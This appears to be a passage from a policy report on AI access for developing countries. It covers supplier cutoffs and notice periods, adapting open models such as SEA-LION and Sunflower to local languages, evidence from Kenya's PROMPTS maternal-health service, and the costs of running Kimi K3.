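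The assurance that India received in June was apparently oral, so it carries less weight than a written one, and Krishnan's two accounts of it differ. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for the treatment given to allies, or at least for a transparent framework for trusted partners. Washington has not provided that transparency. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty even among American companies about the trusted-partner programme. The US government had still not published its framework for advanced models in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

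A notice period might have prevented the June shutdown. States must give three months' notice before they leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Anthropic's customers got none. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build its new filter, so with 30 days' notice it could probably have fixed the fault before anyone lost access. But 30 days would be far too long for a flaw that let criminals attack hospitals, so any such rule needs an exception for emergencies, and suppliers will be tempted to overuse it.

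Published criteria would make that harder. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first point. The idea is sensible, but a scale written by American companies would have more authority abroad if recipient states helped write it, as Sharaf's request implies.

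The strongest guarantee would involve more than one supplier. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, stocked in 2019, for countries that have kept their safeguards obligations and cannot get reactor fuel elsewhere. Under a similar AI agreement, several supplier states could promise to replace a service that one of them cuts off without good cause. Members would then lose access for breaking the rules, but not because of a quarrel in Washington or Beijing. A replacement of similar quality would be hard to find, since the most capable hosted models come from a few companies in one country.

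Published models already serve as a reserve of this kind, with no entry conditions and no committee to decide who deserves help. They protect a state from being cut off, whether arbitrarily or because it broke its commitments.

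## SEA-LION and other open models adapted to local languages and public services

A downloaded model is of limited use to a country until someone trains it on the languages people speak there. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has been doing this for Southeast Asia since 2023 with a family of models called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). It takes models published by foreign companies and trains them further on regional text. This has raised test scores considerably, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a leading model. There is much less evidence that adapted models improve people's health, schooling or income. The main randomized trial of a service that now uses an adapted model took place in Kenya, before the service adopted the model.

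### How a team adapts an open model

A team's choice of base model can matter more than the adaptation. SEA-LION's third version builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, *SEA-LION*, 2025). The team measured progress on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests in the region's languages. Unadapted Gemma scored 55.33, higher than Sailor2 (43.13) and SeaLLMs (39.19), two models of similar size that other teams had already adapted to Southeast Asia.

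The base model comes with a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A team adapting the model can replace the tokenizer, but most teams keep it because the model's weights were trained with that vocabulary.

The next step is continued training on local text. The model still predicts the next token, as in its original training, but now largely in Thai, Vietnamese or Tamil. Ng and colleagues took pages in ten languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added English text and computer code. A model trained only on new material tends to lose old skills, so the mixture matters. After small trial runs, they settled on 200 billion tokens, with 55 per cent in Southeast Asian languages, 25 per cent in English and 20 per cent in code. Training took about six days for Llama and ten for Gemma on eight rented Amazon machines with a total of 64 Nvidia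 H100 chips.

The model is now better at Thai but worse at following requests. Instruction tuning corrects this by training it on requests paired with good answers. Ng and colleagues first used about 9.5 million pairs, mostly English mathematics, reasoning and code, then 7.3 million more. The second batch included 5 million pairs in Southeast Asian languages, generated by two larger open models, one from Google and one from Alibaba. The team also included examples collected from native speakers, but foreign models generated much of the data that taught SEA-LION to converse in local languages.

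The original Llama scored 41.48 on SEA-HELM, and the adapted model reached 50.76 after the first round of instruction tuning and 59.49 after the second. The last steps were to train the model to prefer the better of two answers and to merge several versions by blending their weights. Preference training made the model better at conversation but cut its average from 58.01 to 51.30. Merging recovered the loss, and the finished model scored 61.84.

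A test translated from English mostly measures knowledge of English-speaking countries, so AI Singapore has native speakers write or check the questions in its local-language test, SEA-HELM. It also adjusts scores so that zero means no better than guessing. The leaderboard is public, but AI Singapore is still evaluating its own models on its own test. Ng and colleagues list 11 languages that their models support but tested only Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. SEA-HELM has since added Filipino, Malay and Burmese. It still lacks Khmer and Lao, the national languages of two of the region's poorer countries.

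### Why the number of tokens matters

Companies that host models usually charge by the token, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. A sentence that takes three times as many tokens in another language as in English therefore costs about three times as much to process.

Take a health service that answers 15,000 questions a day, and suppose that a question and its answer together take 300 tokens in English. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the daily bill is

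15,000 × 300 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $9.

If the same exchange takes 900 tokens in another language, the daily cost is $27, or nearly $10,000 a year compared with about $3,300 in English. A ministry that runs its own copy pays for chips and electricity instead, but the ratio is similar. Chips that could handle 15,000 questions in English would handle about 5,000 in that language, and each answer would take three times as long to appear.

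The difference arises because a tokenizer's vocabulary consists of sequences that were common in the text its makers used. Frequent English words each get their own token. A Khmer letter takes three bytes to store, and a tokenizer built with little Khmer text may use a separate token for each byte.

AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the newest version of SEA-LION, two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 with Nvidia's tokenizer unchanged. That tokenizer splits the same Khmer, Lao or Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier one that AI Singapore designed for the region. The same training budget therefore covers only about a fifth as much Khmer. The finished models can take in 128,000 tokens at once, so a clinical manual in one of these languages that takes 40,000 tokens with the older tokenizer would be too long for them, at about 200,000 tokens with Nvidia's.

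Anyone with a model's weights can change its vocabulary, but must then retrain the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) reports that SeaLLM, an Alibaba model family for Southeast Asia, represents some non-Latin text up to nine times more compactly than models designed for English. AI Singapore has left changing the vocabulary to future work, although it acknowledges that more training text may bring diminishing returns without this change.

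### What the scores show

AI Singapore has published before-and-after scores for four models:

| Base model | Added text | Chips and time | SEA-HELM before | SEA-HELM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 200 billion tokens | 64 H100s, 6 days | 41.48 | 61.84 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 200 billion | 64 H100s, 10 days | 55.33 | 69.35 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion | 150 billion | 32 H200s, 5 days | 46.89 | 51.57 |
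| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 33.5 billion | 32 H200s, 8 days | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The times cover continued training only. The scores in the first two rows are not comparable with those in the last two because AI Singapore changed the tests in between.

Gains varied widely by language. The biggest model's score rose from 4.98 to 31.35 in Burmese and from 21.83 to 56.35 in Tamil, but by only about two points in Indonesian, which the base model already handled well. Adaptation therefore helped most in the languages Nvidia's model had handled worst, though Burmese remains far behind the others. Filipino rose by about four points even though the continued training included no Filipino text, so some of the gain must have come from related languages or from instruction tuning.

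The same large model, however, became worse at recognizing unsafe requests in Indonesian, where its safety test score fell from 55.19 to 49.32, and slightly worse in Filipino. The smaller model's general knowledge scores fell in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. Because an average can rise while results for a particular task or language fall, a ministry would need to run its own checks on the tasks and languages it cares about.

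Once someone else has paid to train a model, the computing needed to adapt it is cheap. Continued training and tuning took about 16,700 chip-hours for the Gemma model and about 8,700 for the largest Nemotron one, or roughly $50,000 and $26,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. These figures exclude staff, data collection and failed experiments, which probably cost much more than the final run.

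### From Llama and Gemma to Qwen, and on to Nvidia

In November 2025 AI Singapore released a version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) overstated the change by presenting it as abandoning Meta. The same generation of SEA-LION also included a model built on Google's Gemma 3. *OpenSeal* (2026) puts that model's added training at about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, compared with about 100 billion in seven for the Qwen version. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus as foundations of the current family.

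Qwen had practical advantages. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects, and it offered engineering help, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the tests. The resulting model ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) adds that it can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so many more offices can use it than can run a much larger model such as Kimi K3. Computer Weekly describes the model as an alternative to Western-centric AI. But language skill alone would not have favored Alibaba a year earlier, when Ng and colleagues found that a small Qwen 2.5 scored 44.58, well below Gemma 2.

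AI Singapore built a later model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, on a newer Qwen, and by September 2026 it had also moved to the American Nemotron 3. This counts against the suggestion, made about China's open models, that countries that adopt a technology will naturally adopt its owner's standards. A customer that can change its base model between versions is hard to tie to one supplier. It keeps its regional text, tests and trained staff each time, but it has to repeat the training and still needs some company to publish the next base model.

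The added training for the Qwen version of SEA-LION took about 1.9 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would probably have required a public body to get inspectors' approval before teaching a published model seven regional languages.

### Sunflower: a small budget and many small languages

Uganda is a better test of whether poorer countries can repeat Singapore's success, since Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world. Sunbird AI, which is based in Uganda, adapted two Qwen 3 models to the country's 40 or so languages and published them as Sunflower in October 2025.

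Little of the web is in these languages, so Akera and colleagues scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, and worked with a local station, Simba FM, to transcribe more than 500 hours of talk shows. After cleaning the text, they had about 750 million characters. Continued training of the larger model, with 32 billion weights, took about eight hours on eight H200 chips. That would cost less than $200 at the same assumed price of $3 an hour, so the main obstacle was finding text rather than paying for chips.

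The team tested translation in 31 languages, every one for which it could find a professional translator. The test material was meant to resemble daily life in Uganda, from shopping and farming advice to a consultation with a doctor. Unadapted Qwen averaged 0.192 and Sunflower averaged 0.400 on chrF, which measures how closely the characters of a translation match a human's, with 1 being a perfect match. Sunflower also beat the hosted models in the comparison in 24 of the 31 languages. Its average for translation into English was 0.435, against 0.408 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.354 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one failure, ChatGPT misinterpreted a question in Acholi about how to apply for a passport as a question about the distance between two places.

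Sunflower was much weaker on knowledge, which makes it safer to use for translation than for advice. In a multiple-choice test of science, history and mathematics in three African languages, it answered 41.7 per cent of questions correctly, up from 28.2 for Qwen but far below GPT-4o's 64.8. Volunteers found that it still invented facts, missed slang, and sometimes answered in Acholi when someone wrote in Dopadhola, a related language with less training text.

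Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, whose permanent secretary unveiled the model, had broader hopes and suggested that a farmer in Arua or a nurse in Soroti could use it. Sunbird's language technology has at least one public use. Sunbird AI's *Citizen feedback* describes devices outside hospital wards and police stations that once let people choose only a happy or unhappy face. People can now record a complaint in their own language, for example that a drug was out of stock, and software transcribes, translates and summarizes it. Sunbird does not report whether drugs have run out less often since. Akera and colleagues measured translation quality and gathered volunteers' opinions, but did not measure effects on services.

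### Maternal health by text message in Kenya

PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, has much better evidence of use. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, runs it through public clinics. The service began with appointment reminders, and women started replying with questions. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the questions grew from under 100 a day to 15,000. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) reports that the service had reached 4.4 million mothers in Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania by 20 November 2026.

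For years, the AI behind PROMPTS only sorted messages by urgency and sent replies people had written in advance. In 2024 Jacaranda completed UlizaLlama, a Swahili model built on Meta's Llama that composes its own answers. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* describes a later Llama-based version, UlizaMama, which answered over 12,000 questions a day in Kenya. Jacaranda too has since changed suppliers, moving to Google's Gemma, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*. The model passes riskier questions to nurses.

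*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of the service in 40 health facilities. Staff at half of them invited women to join, and about 85 per cent of those invited did. The researchers surveyed more than 5,500 women after birth. Women from the facilities that offered PROMPTS knew more about pregnancy, had prepared better for the birth, attended more routine care, looked after their newborns better and received fuller care after the birth. The gains were small, at 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. A gain of 0.08 would move a typical woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, which is probably what matters most for survival. The women reported their own behaviour, and the trial was too small to detect changes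 in deaths or illness.

These results do not measure the effect of the adapted model, UlizaLlama. The trial ran from November 2021 to August 2022, and Context reported in 2024 that PROMPTS was still sending pre-written replies while it waited for the model. The trial is good evidence that reminders, advice and a helpdesk have some benefit. No published trial has measured whether a fine-tuned language model makes the service better or worse. Jacaranda could test this by giving some mothers the model's answers and others the pre-written ones.

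Funders quote larger effects. The Rockefeller Foundation says that enrolled women are 20 per cent more likely to make the recommended four prenatal visits. But women who choose to enrol may already be more inclined to go to a clinic, so such figures deserve less weight than the trial's unless the comparison accounts for this.

Jacaranda has better evidence about speed. In 2024 it noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months, many of them repeats, because replies were slow. The model had been passing questions on topics it could not handle to the nurses. Jacaranda retrained it on more topics, and response times fell. In Ghana, replies slowed from under two seconds to as much as 45 seconds because the system kept retrying incomplete records for about 5 per cent of its 27,000 users there. Ordinary monitoring showed nothing offline. The fault lay in the software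 around the model, so a hosted model might not have prevented it, but it shows that a health service still needs engineers long after it downloads a model.

### Whether only open weights allow this

Local adaptation does not always require open weights, though supporters of release sometimes treat it as if it did. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and anyone can give one local documents to consult when it answers. The best hosted models may not need adapting for the larger languages. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared answers from five models with those of local clinicians. The hosted Gemini-2 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 4.49 and 4.48 out of 5. All five models, including two with published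 weights, beat the clinicians and did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. The study rated written answers, not the treatment of patients, but its results make it hard to argue that African health workers must have a specially adapted model.

Comparisons with today's best hosted models are scarce. The hosted models that Akera and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Sunflower's lead over Gemini in translation into English was small enough that it may have disappeared. *SEA-LION-v4.8* compares its models only with Nvidia's, so a Thai ministry cannot use its results to choose between SEA-LION and a subscription to a hosted model. Most likely, hosted models lead on knowledge and reasoning, while adapted ones can compete in languages too small to interest a global company. Developers also have to keep renewing that advantage,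 because the next base model may already be better at the language than the adapted one.

Some needs do require the weights:

- **Working offline.** *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the device itself. UNICEF's *AI in Play* makes a similar case for children in rural Mali, where connections are unreliable.
- **Keeping records in the country.** Holding the weights allows this but does not ensure it. Jacaranda, for one, expanded PROMPTS with help from Amazon's cloud business, as AWS's *Jacaranda Health Case Study* describes.
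- **Changing the model deeply.** Replacing a tokenizer or merging models means altering the weights directly, which fine-tuning services do not normally allow.
- **Passing the result on.** AI Singapore can give SEA-LION to a company in Jakarta, and the Indonesian company GoTo has released its own free model for Indonesian and four regional languages, as Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, reports.

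Organizations that adapt an open-weight model don't have to release their version unless the base model's licence requires it. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organization, built two assistants on the downloadable Llama 3.1 but keeps them proprietary, according to *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026).

The first three of these needs require holding the weights, which a developer could allow without publishing them. AI Singapore would be an obvious candidate for one of the licences to hold weights that Haydn Belfield proposes, because it is a public body with a fixed address and its government could sign an agreement on its behalf. Sunbird AI might have waited much longer for a licence, which would probably have stopped it from giving Sunflower away. Publication therefore matters most for small groups that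 no supplier would have thought to negotiate with. A closed developer could also offer to do the adaptation itself in return for safety commitments, but it would then decide which languages to support.

### Who supplied the data, skills and money

None of these projects needed the base model's owner to agree to the idea, but all of them needed outside help of some kind.

Singapore came closest to funding its own adaptation work. Its National Research Foundation funds SEA-LION, though Alibaba's engineers helped with the Qwen version, and Nvidia is credited alongside AI Singapore in the results for the newest models. SEA-LION also serves Indonesians, Cambodians and others whose governments did not pay for it. They benefit indirectly, from a model that a foreign company publishes and a rich neighbour adapts for the region. But Singapore sets the priorities, and Tamil, one of its official languages,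 has had much more attention than Khmer.

In Uganda, most of the expertise was local. Sunbird's staff did the work with Makerere University, and broadcasters and cultural groups supplied recordings and text. The money came from the Hewlett Foundation in the United States and from Canada's International Development Research Centre.

Jacaranda drew more on foreign technology companies. IDRC, the Canadian centre, reports that it and Google's foundation paid for UlizaLlama. The Standard's *Jacaranda to roll out AI-driven initiatives to improve healthcare systems* reports that seven technical experts from Google's charitable arm worked with the Nairobi team for about six months. Microsoft Research and Kenya's Strathmore University helped build the models that sort messages. The mothers supplied the most valuable data, millions of real conversations.

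A donor can withdraw this kind of support even though nobody can withdraw the weights. Williams reports that PROMPTS costs about $2.50 for each mother over her time with the service. That comes to $11 million for 4.4 million mothers, most of which would have been needed even if the model had been free. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* expects African governments to take over paying for the service. Until they do, it can lose its funding just as a subscriber can lose access to a hosted model, though with more warning.

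## Kimi K3: the cost of running a free model and who earns from it

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, while Sunflower's larger model has 32 billion and fits on a single graphics card. Running one copy of K3 takes at least eight of Nvidia's newest chips or sixteen of an older kind. A ministry with moderate demand would pay several times more to run K3 itself than to use it through a hosting company. In practice, mainly companies with data centres use the weights, and most users in poorer countries benefit through the prices those companies charge.

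### Why one copy fills two servers

Moonshot published Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the download. Each weight therefore takes up half a byte, and the model's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot also used MXFP4 in the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with coarsely rounded weights.

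The actual files are a little larger. The cloud company Hyperstack measured them at 1,561 gigabytes. MXFP4 stores an extra byte for every 32 weights to record their scale, which adds about 88 gigabytes. Most of the remaining difference comes from parts that Moonshot kept at higher precision, including the attention layers and the component that processes images, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explains. Downloading the files takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second.

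A common type of AI server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. K3 therefore needs two servers, which leaves about 700 gigabytes for conversations in progress. An 8-bit version would take 2.8 terabytes and need three servers, but there is little reason to make one, since storing the already rounded weights in more space would not make them more accurate.

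K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token because it is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 896 small sub-networks and send each token to 16 of them. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the next token may need a different 16.

Advice on how much hardware Kimi K3 needs varies widely. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, lists two H200 servers as a tested setup. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on one server with eight of the newer B300 chips and needs at least sixteen B200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 H200s for a single copy of the model, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. The low figures are enough to run the model, but more chips let more people use it at once without long waits.

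### What a ministry would pay

Take a ministry that answers 15,000 questions a day, as many as the Kenyan text-message service PROMPTS receives. K3 always reasons before it answers, and the reasoning adds to the output, so suppose that each question takes 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* gives prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One question then costs

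1,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 + 1,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.018.

That comes to $270 a day, or about $99,000 a year.

Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, reports that a company paid $13,200 a month to rent four H200s to run a DeepSeek model. This was double what it had been paying for Anthropic's Claude, and the company also could not match DeepSeek's list price. At the same rent, the sixteen H200s that K3 needs would cost $52,800 a month, or about $634,000 a year.

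Buying is cheaper if the chips stay useful long enough. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) puts the price of 64 chips at about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and their power draw at 45 kilowatts, or about 700 watts each, which fits the H200. A quarter of that hardware would cost about $600,000, or $150,000 a year over four years. Electricity would add about $22,000 a year, assuming a price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and half as much power again for cooling and other equipment.

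The table compares these options with some others. It leaves out staff.

| Option | Chips | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on a rented 96-gigabyte card | 1 | $13,000 |
| K3 from a host, answers within a day | none | $49,000 |
| K3 from a host, immediate answers | none | $99,000 |
| K3 on H200s the ministry buys | 16 | $172,000 |
| K3 on rented H200s | 16 | $634,000 |
| K3 on rented B300s | 8 | $760,000 |
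| K3 on the scale Moonshot recommends, rented B200s | 64 | $5.3 million |

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent for the newer chips at $10.85 an hour for the B300 and $9.52 for the B200. *GPU rental prices*, from overfeed.news, gives a typical rent of $1.46 an hour for the single card. Doubleword, another company that hosts K3, charges half price for requests it may take up to a day to answer.

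Running a copy also takes skilled people. If three engineers cost $40,000 each, the ministry's total rises to about $292,000 a year with bought chips and $754,000 with rented ones. To break even with the hosted price, it would need about 44,000 questions a day with bought chips and 115,000 with rented ones. These figures are sensitive to hardware prices. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the minimum outlay at 2 million yuan, about half the sum assumed here for sixteen chips. Even at that price, with power and staff included, the ministry would pay more than twice as much as for the hosted service.

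Answering 115,000 questions a day would require an average of over 1,300 output tokens per second around the clock. vLLM measured 118 per second for a single user on sixteen newer chips, without an add-on that roughly triples the speed. Serving many users at once raises total output considerably, so the average may be achievable, but most people ask questions during the day, when the required rate would be higher.

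Hosts can charge less because they keep their chips busy. The chips have to read the weights they need from memory to produce a token, and one reading can serve many users whose requests arrive together. A host with customers in many time zones can group requests this way at most hours, whereas a ministry with 15,000 questions a day pays for two servers that are idle much of the time.

Some ministries have good reason to pay more, such as keeping sensitive data at home or staying on one version of a model. Moonshot AI plans to retire its hosted K2 models, K3's predecessors, by the end of December 2026 (*Model Pricing*). A hospital that had validated a tool on K2.6 could keep using the published weights, which fit on one H200 server. Renting that server would cost about $317,000 a year at the rate in Downing's example. Another host might offer K2.6 for much less, but only as long as enough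 customers wanted it.

### Where the money goes

If the ministry rents chips to run the model itself, the $634,000 goes to a cloud company. Part of what that company already paid for its servers went to Nvidia, and part of Nvidia's income went to memory-chip makers. Moonshot earns nothing, because its licence is free for a user like the ministry. If the ministry buys hosted answers instead, the $99,000 goes to Moonshot or a rival host, which also has to pay for chips and electricity. In both cases, nearly all the money leaves the country unless the data centre is domestic.

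More of the money stays in the country if a local company builds the service. Suppose a firm in Nairobi charges the ministry $200,000 a year for a health helpline and pays a foreign host $99,000 for K3's answers. The remaining $101,000 pays for local wages, taxes and profit. The firm gets the same model as a competitor in London and knows more about Kenyan clinics. Building applications is probably the most realistic way for a poorer country to earn from a model of this size, but firms could already do this with closed models they could access through an API.

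*Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese commentary, concludes that in practice Moonshot opened the model to cloud companies, hosts, large businesses and application developers. 张 lists six foreign hosting and software projects that were ready to run K3 on the day the weights came out, and Huawei announced support on its own chips. In *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, Martindale (2026) expects memory makers to benefit whatever happens, which is plausible because K3 has to keep 1.56 terabytes in fast memory.

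### Why companies give the weights away

Chip and cloud companies gain when models are free because models and computing power are what economists call complements, meaning that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Hyperstack and Lambda, which both rent out chips, published instructions for running K3 on their machines. By 张's account, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among 25 organizations that signed an open letter on 24 July urging Washington not to restrict open weights too early, and four days later there were 133 signatories. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Commercial interests explain much of who signed and who didn't, though they don't make either side's argument wrong.

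A developer like Moonshot gives up something it could have sold when it publishes a model's weights, so it needs a different reason to publish them. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access. Publishing K3 loses it fewer customers than publishing a model that runs on a laptop would, because most people who want to use a 2.8-trillion-weight model have to go to a host, and Moonshot is the obvious one. The licence also requires the largest rival hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may bring in fees.

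Publishing K3 also brought Moonshot publicity. The head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face said that K3 had received more than 4,000 likes in 30 minutes, faster than any earlier release. Such attention helps a young company hire and attract investors, though nobody has estimated how much it was worth to Moonshot.

Outsiders improve the product too. Moonshot released FlashKDA, code that speeds up one of K3's unusual components, and vLLM's developers adopted it. An independent programmer then made it faster on an older Nvidia chip, and vLLM's developers tested the changes within a day and built them into their own version of the code. Moonshot can use such improvements in its own service without paying for the work.

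Outside hosts can also serve customers Moonshot doesn't have the capacity for. On 19 July, three days after K3's launch, Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power, according to a headline linked from *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). Moonshot loses revenue when it turns away paying customers, but it loses less if they try K3 elsewhere and come back later.

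### How users can gain when no revenue stays at home

A country that imports all its AI still benefits when the price falls, as it would with medicines. 快刀青衣 puts K3's price at about a third of what closed models of the same ability cost. This slightly overstates K3's ability, since Moonshot AI itself acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But the difference will hardly matter for many public services.

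At three times K3's price, the ministry's 15,000 daily questions would cost about $296,000 a year instead of $99,000. It is tempting to count the whole difference of $197,000 as the gain, but the ministry might have bought less at the higher price. Suppose it would have paid for only 5,000 questions a day at $0.054 each. It saves $0.036 on each of those. The other 10,000 were worth less to it than $0.054 but at least $0.018, so on average they bring a gain of about half the price difference, or $0.018. The daily gain is

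5,000 × $0.036 + 10,000 × $0.018 = $360,

or about $131,000 a year. This is still more than the ministry spends on K3, and it appears in no trade statistics or company accounts.

It is less certain how much of the gain comes from publishing the weights, since Moonshot could have kept K3 closed and still sold it cheaply. Publication does limit how much Moonshot can charge later, because customers can switch hosts without changing models. Price competition seems modest so far for immediate answers, where Doubleword and Moonshot charge the same. It is stronger for work that can wait, where Doubleword charges 50 per cent of the standard price and Moonshot 60 per cent. Closed providers may also cut their prices in response to open models, which would benefit people who have never used an open model.

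*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, estimates that customers across the whole market would save roughly $25 billion a year if they switched wherever an open model was cheaper and at least as good. The paper uses data from the OpenRouter marketplace, where closed models had about 80 per cent of all use, although cheaper open models often did as well or nearly as well on standard tests.

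That figure shows how large the price differences were in 2025, but it probably overstates what customers would gain. A bank may pay extra for reliability, support or a contract that its lawyers trust, none of which appears in test scores. The estimate also extrapolates from one marketplace to the whole industry. For recipient states, the bigger problem is that most of the savings would go to customers who already spend heavily on AI, largely in rich countries. A clinic in Malawi that spends nothing on AI would save nothing, although it may gain a great deal if a lower price lets it start using it.

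### What the adoption figures count

The most common measure of adoption is downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that over a year Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of new models on Hugging Face, slightly ahead of American developers. But these shares show where the models were made, not where they were used. Download counts also include automated and repeat downloads, and may leave out states that use K3 through a hosting provider.

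Derivative models are better evidence that someone did some work. By early 2025, Alibaba had counted more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. Most such counts include a student's weekend experiment and a national project like SEA-LION as one model each, and they don't show whether anyone uses the models.

Marketplaces measure actual use. OpenRouter, where Chinese models led in June 2026, ranks models by tokens used, so a model that reasons at length registers more use than a concise one that gives the same answer. Its customers are mainly software developers, and it has no data on people who run their own copies of a model or buy access directly from its owner.

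The most careful evidence concerns science. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used software to search 21 million articles for language models and to separate the models researchers had used from those they had only mentioned. It found about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 in which researchers had used a model. Among papers that used only one family of models, which suggests a deliberate choice, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight family in the first half of 2026. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent. Qwen alone reached 22.0 per cent, while Kimi appeared in 19 of some 16,000 papers, all from before K3's release.

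Much of the growth came from researchers in China using Chinese models. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight family in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. Other open-weight families were used in 15.0 per cent of papers with a Chinese institution and 18.5 per cent of those with no visible link. If openness were the attraction, researchers in China should have favoured those models too. Dunivin concludes that scientists choose models for their combination of price, performance, language and local support, and that open release is as much an industrial strategy as a scientific ideal.

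Adoption outside China is still substantial. About 28 per cent of papers with no link to China used an open-weight model, adding the two figures for those papers. But Dunivin does not report results for Kenya, Indonesia or any other recipient state, and had data on the authors' countries for only about 40 per cent of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. Published papers also lag behind practice, and a researcher's choice of model is weak evidence of what a clinic or a tax office uses.

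None of these measures shows how much poorer countries gain from open models. Measuring that gain would require data on who uses services built on the models, what those users would otherwise have had, and whether they are better off. The trial of PROMPTS came closest to providing this, but it took place before the service had its adapted model.

### Equal permission and unequal means

K3's licence gives a ministry in Lilongwe the same right to run the model as a bank in Frankfurt. The bank can afford sixteen chips, or already has them, but the ministry may have neither the money nor a data centre to house them. K3 suggests that open release distributes permission fairly, but not the ability to use it. The permission is still useful because a country can run the model on any computing power it later acquires, and several hosts can compete to serve it in the meantime.

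One remedy is to share the hardware. Three ministries that each handle 15,000 questions a day would just about break even on bought chips, and eight would break even on rented ones. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, explains how the centre's users can run Moonshot's smaller model on a single server. A regional centre in East Africa or Southeast Asia could likewise run K3 for its members and switch to a better model when one appeared. The members would have to agree on whose work goes first when demand peaks and which country's law protects the data, and they would depend on chip exporters.

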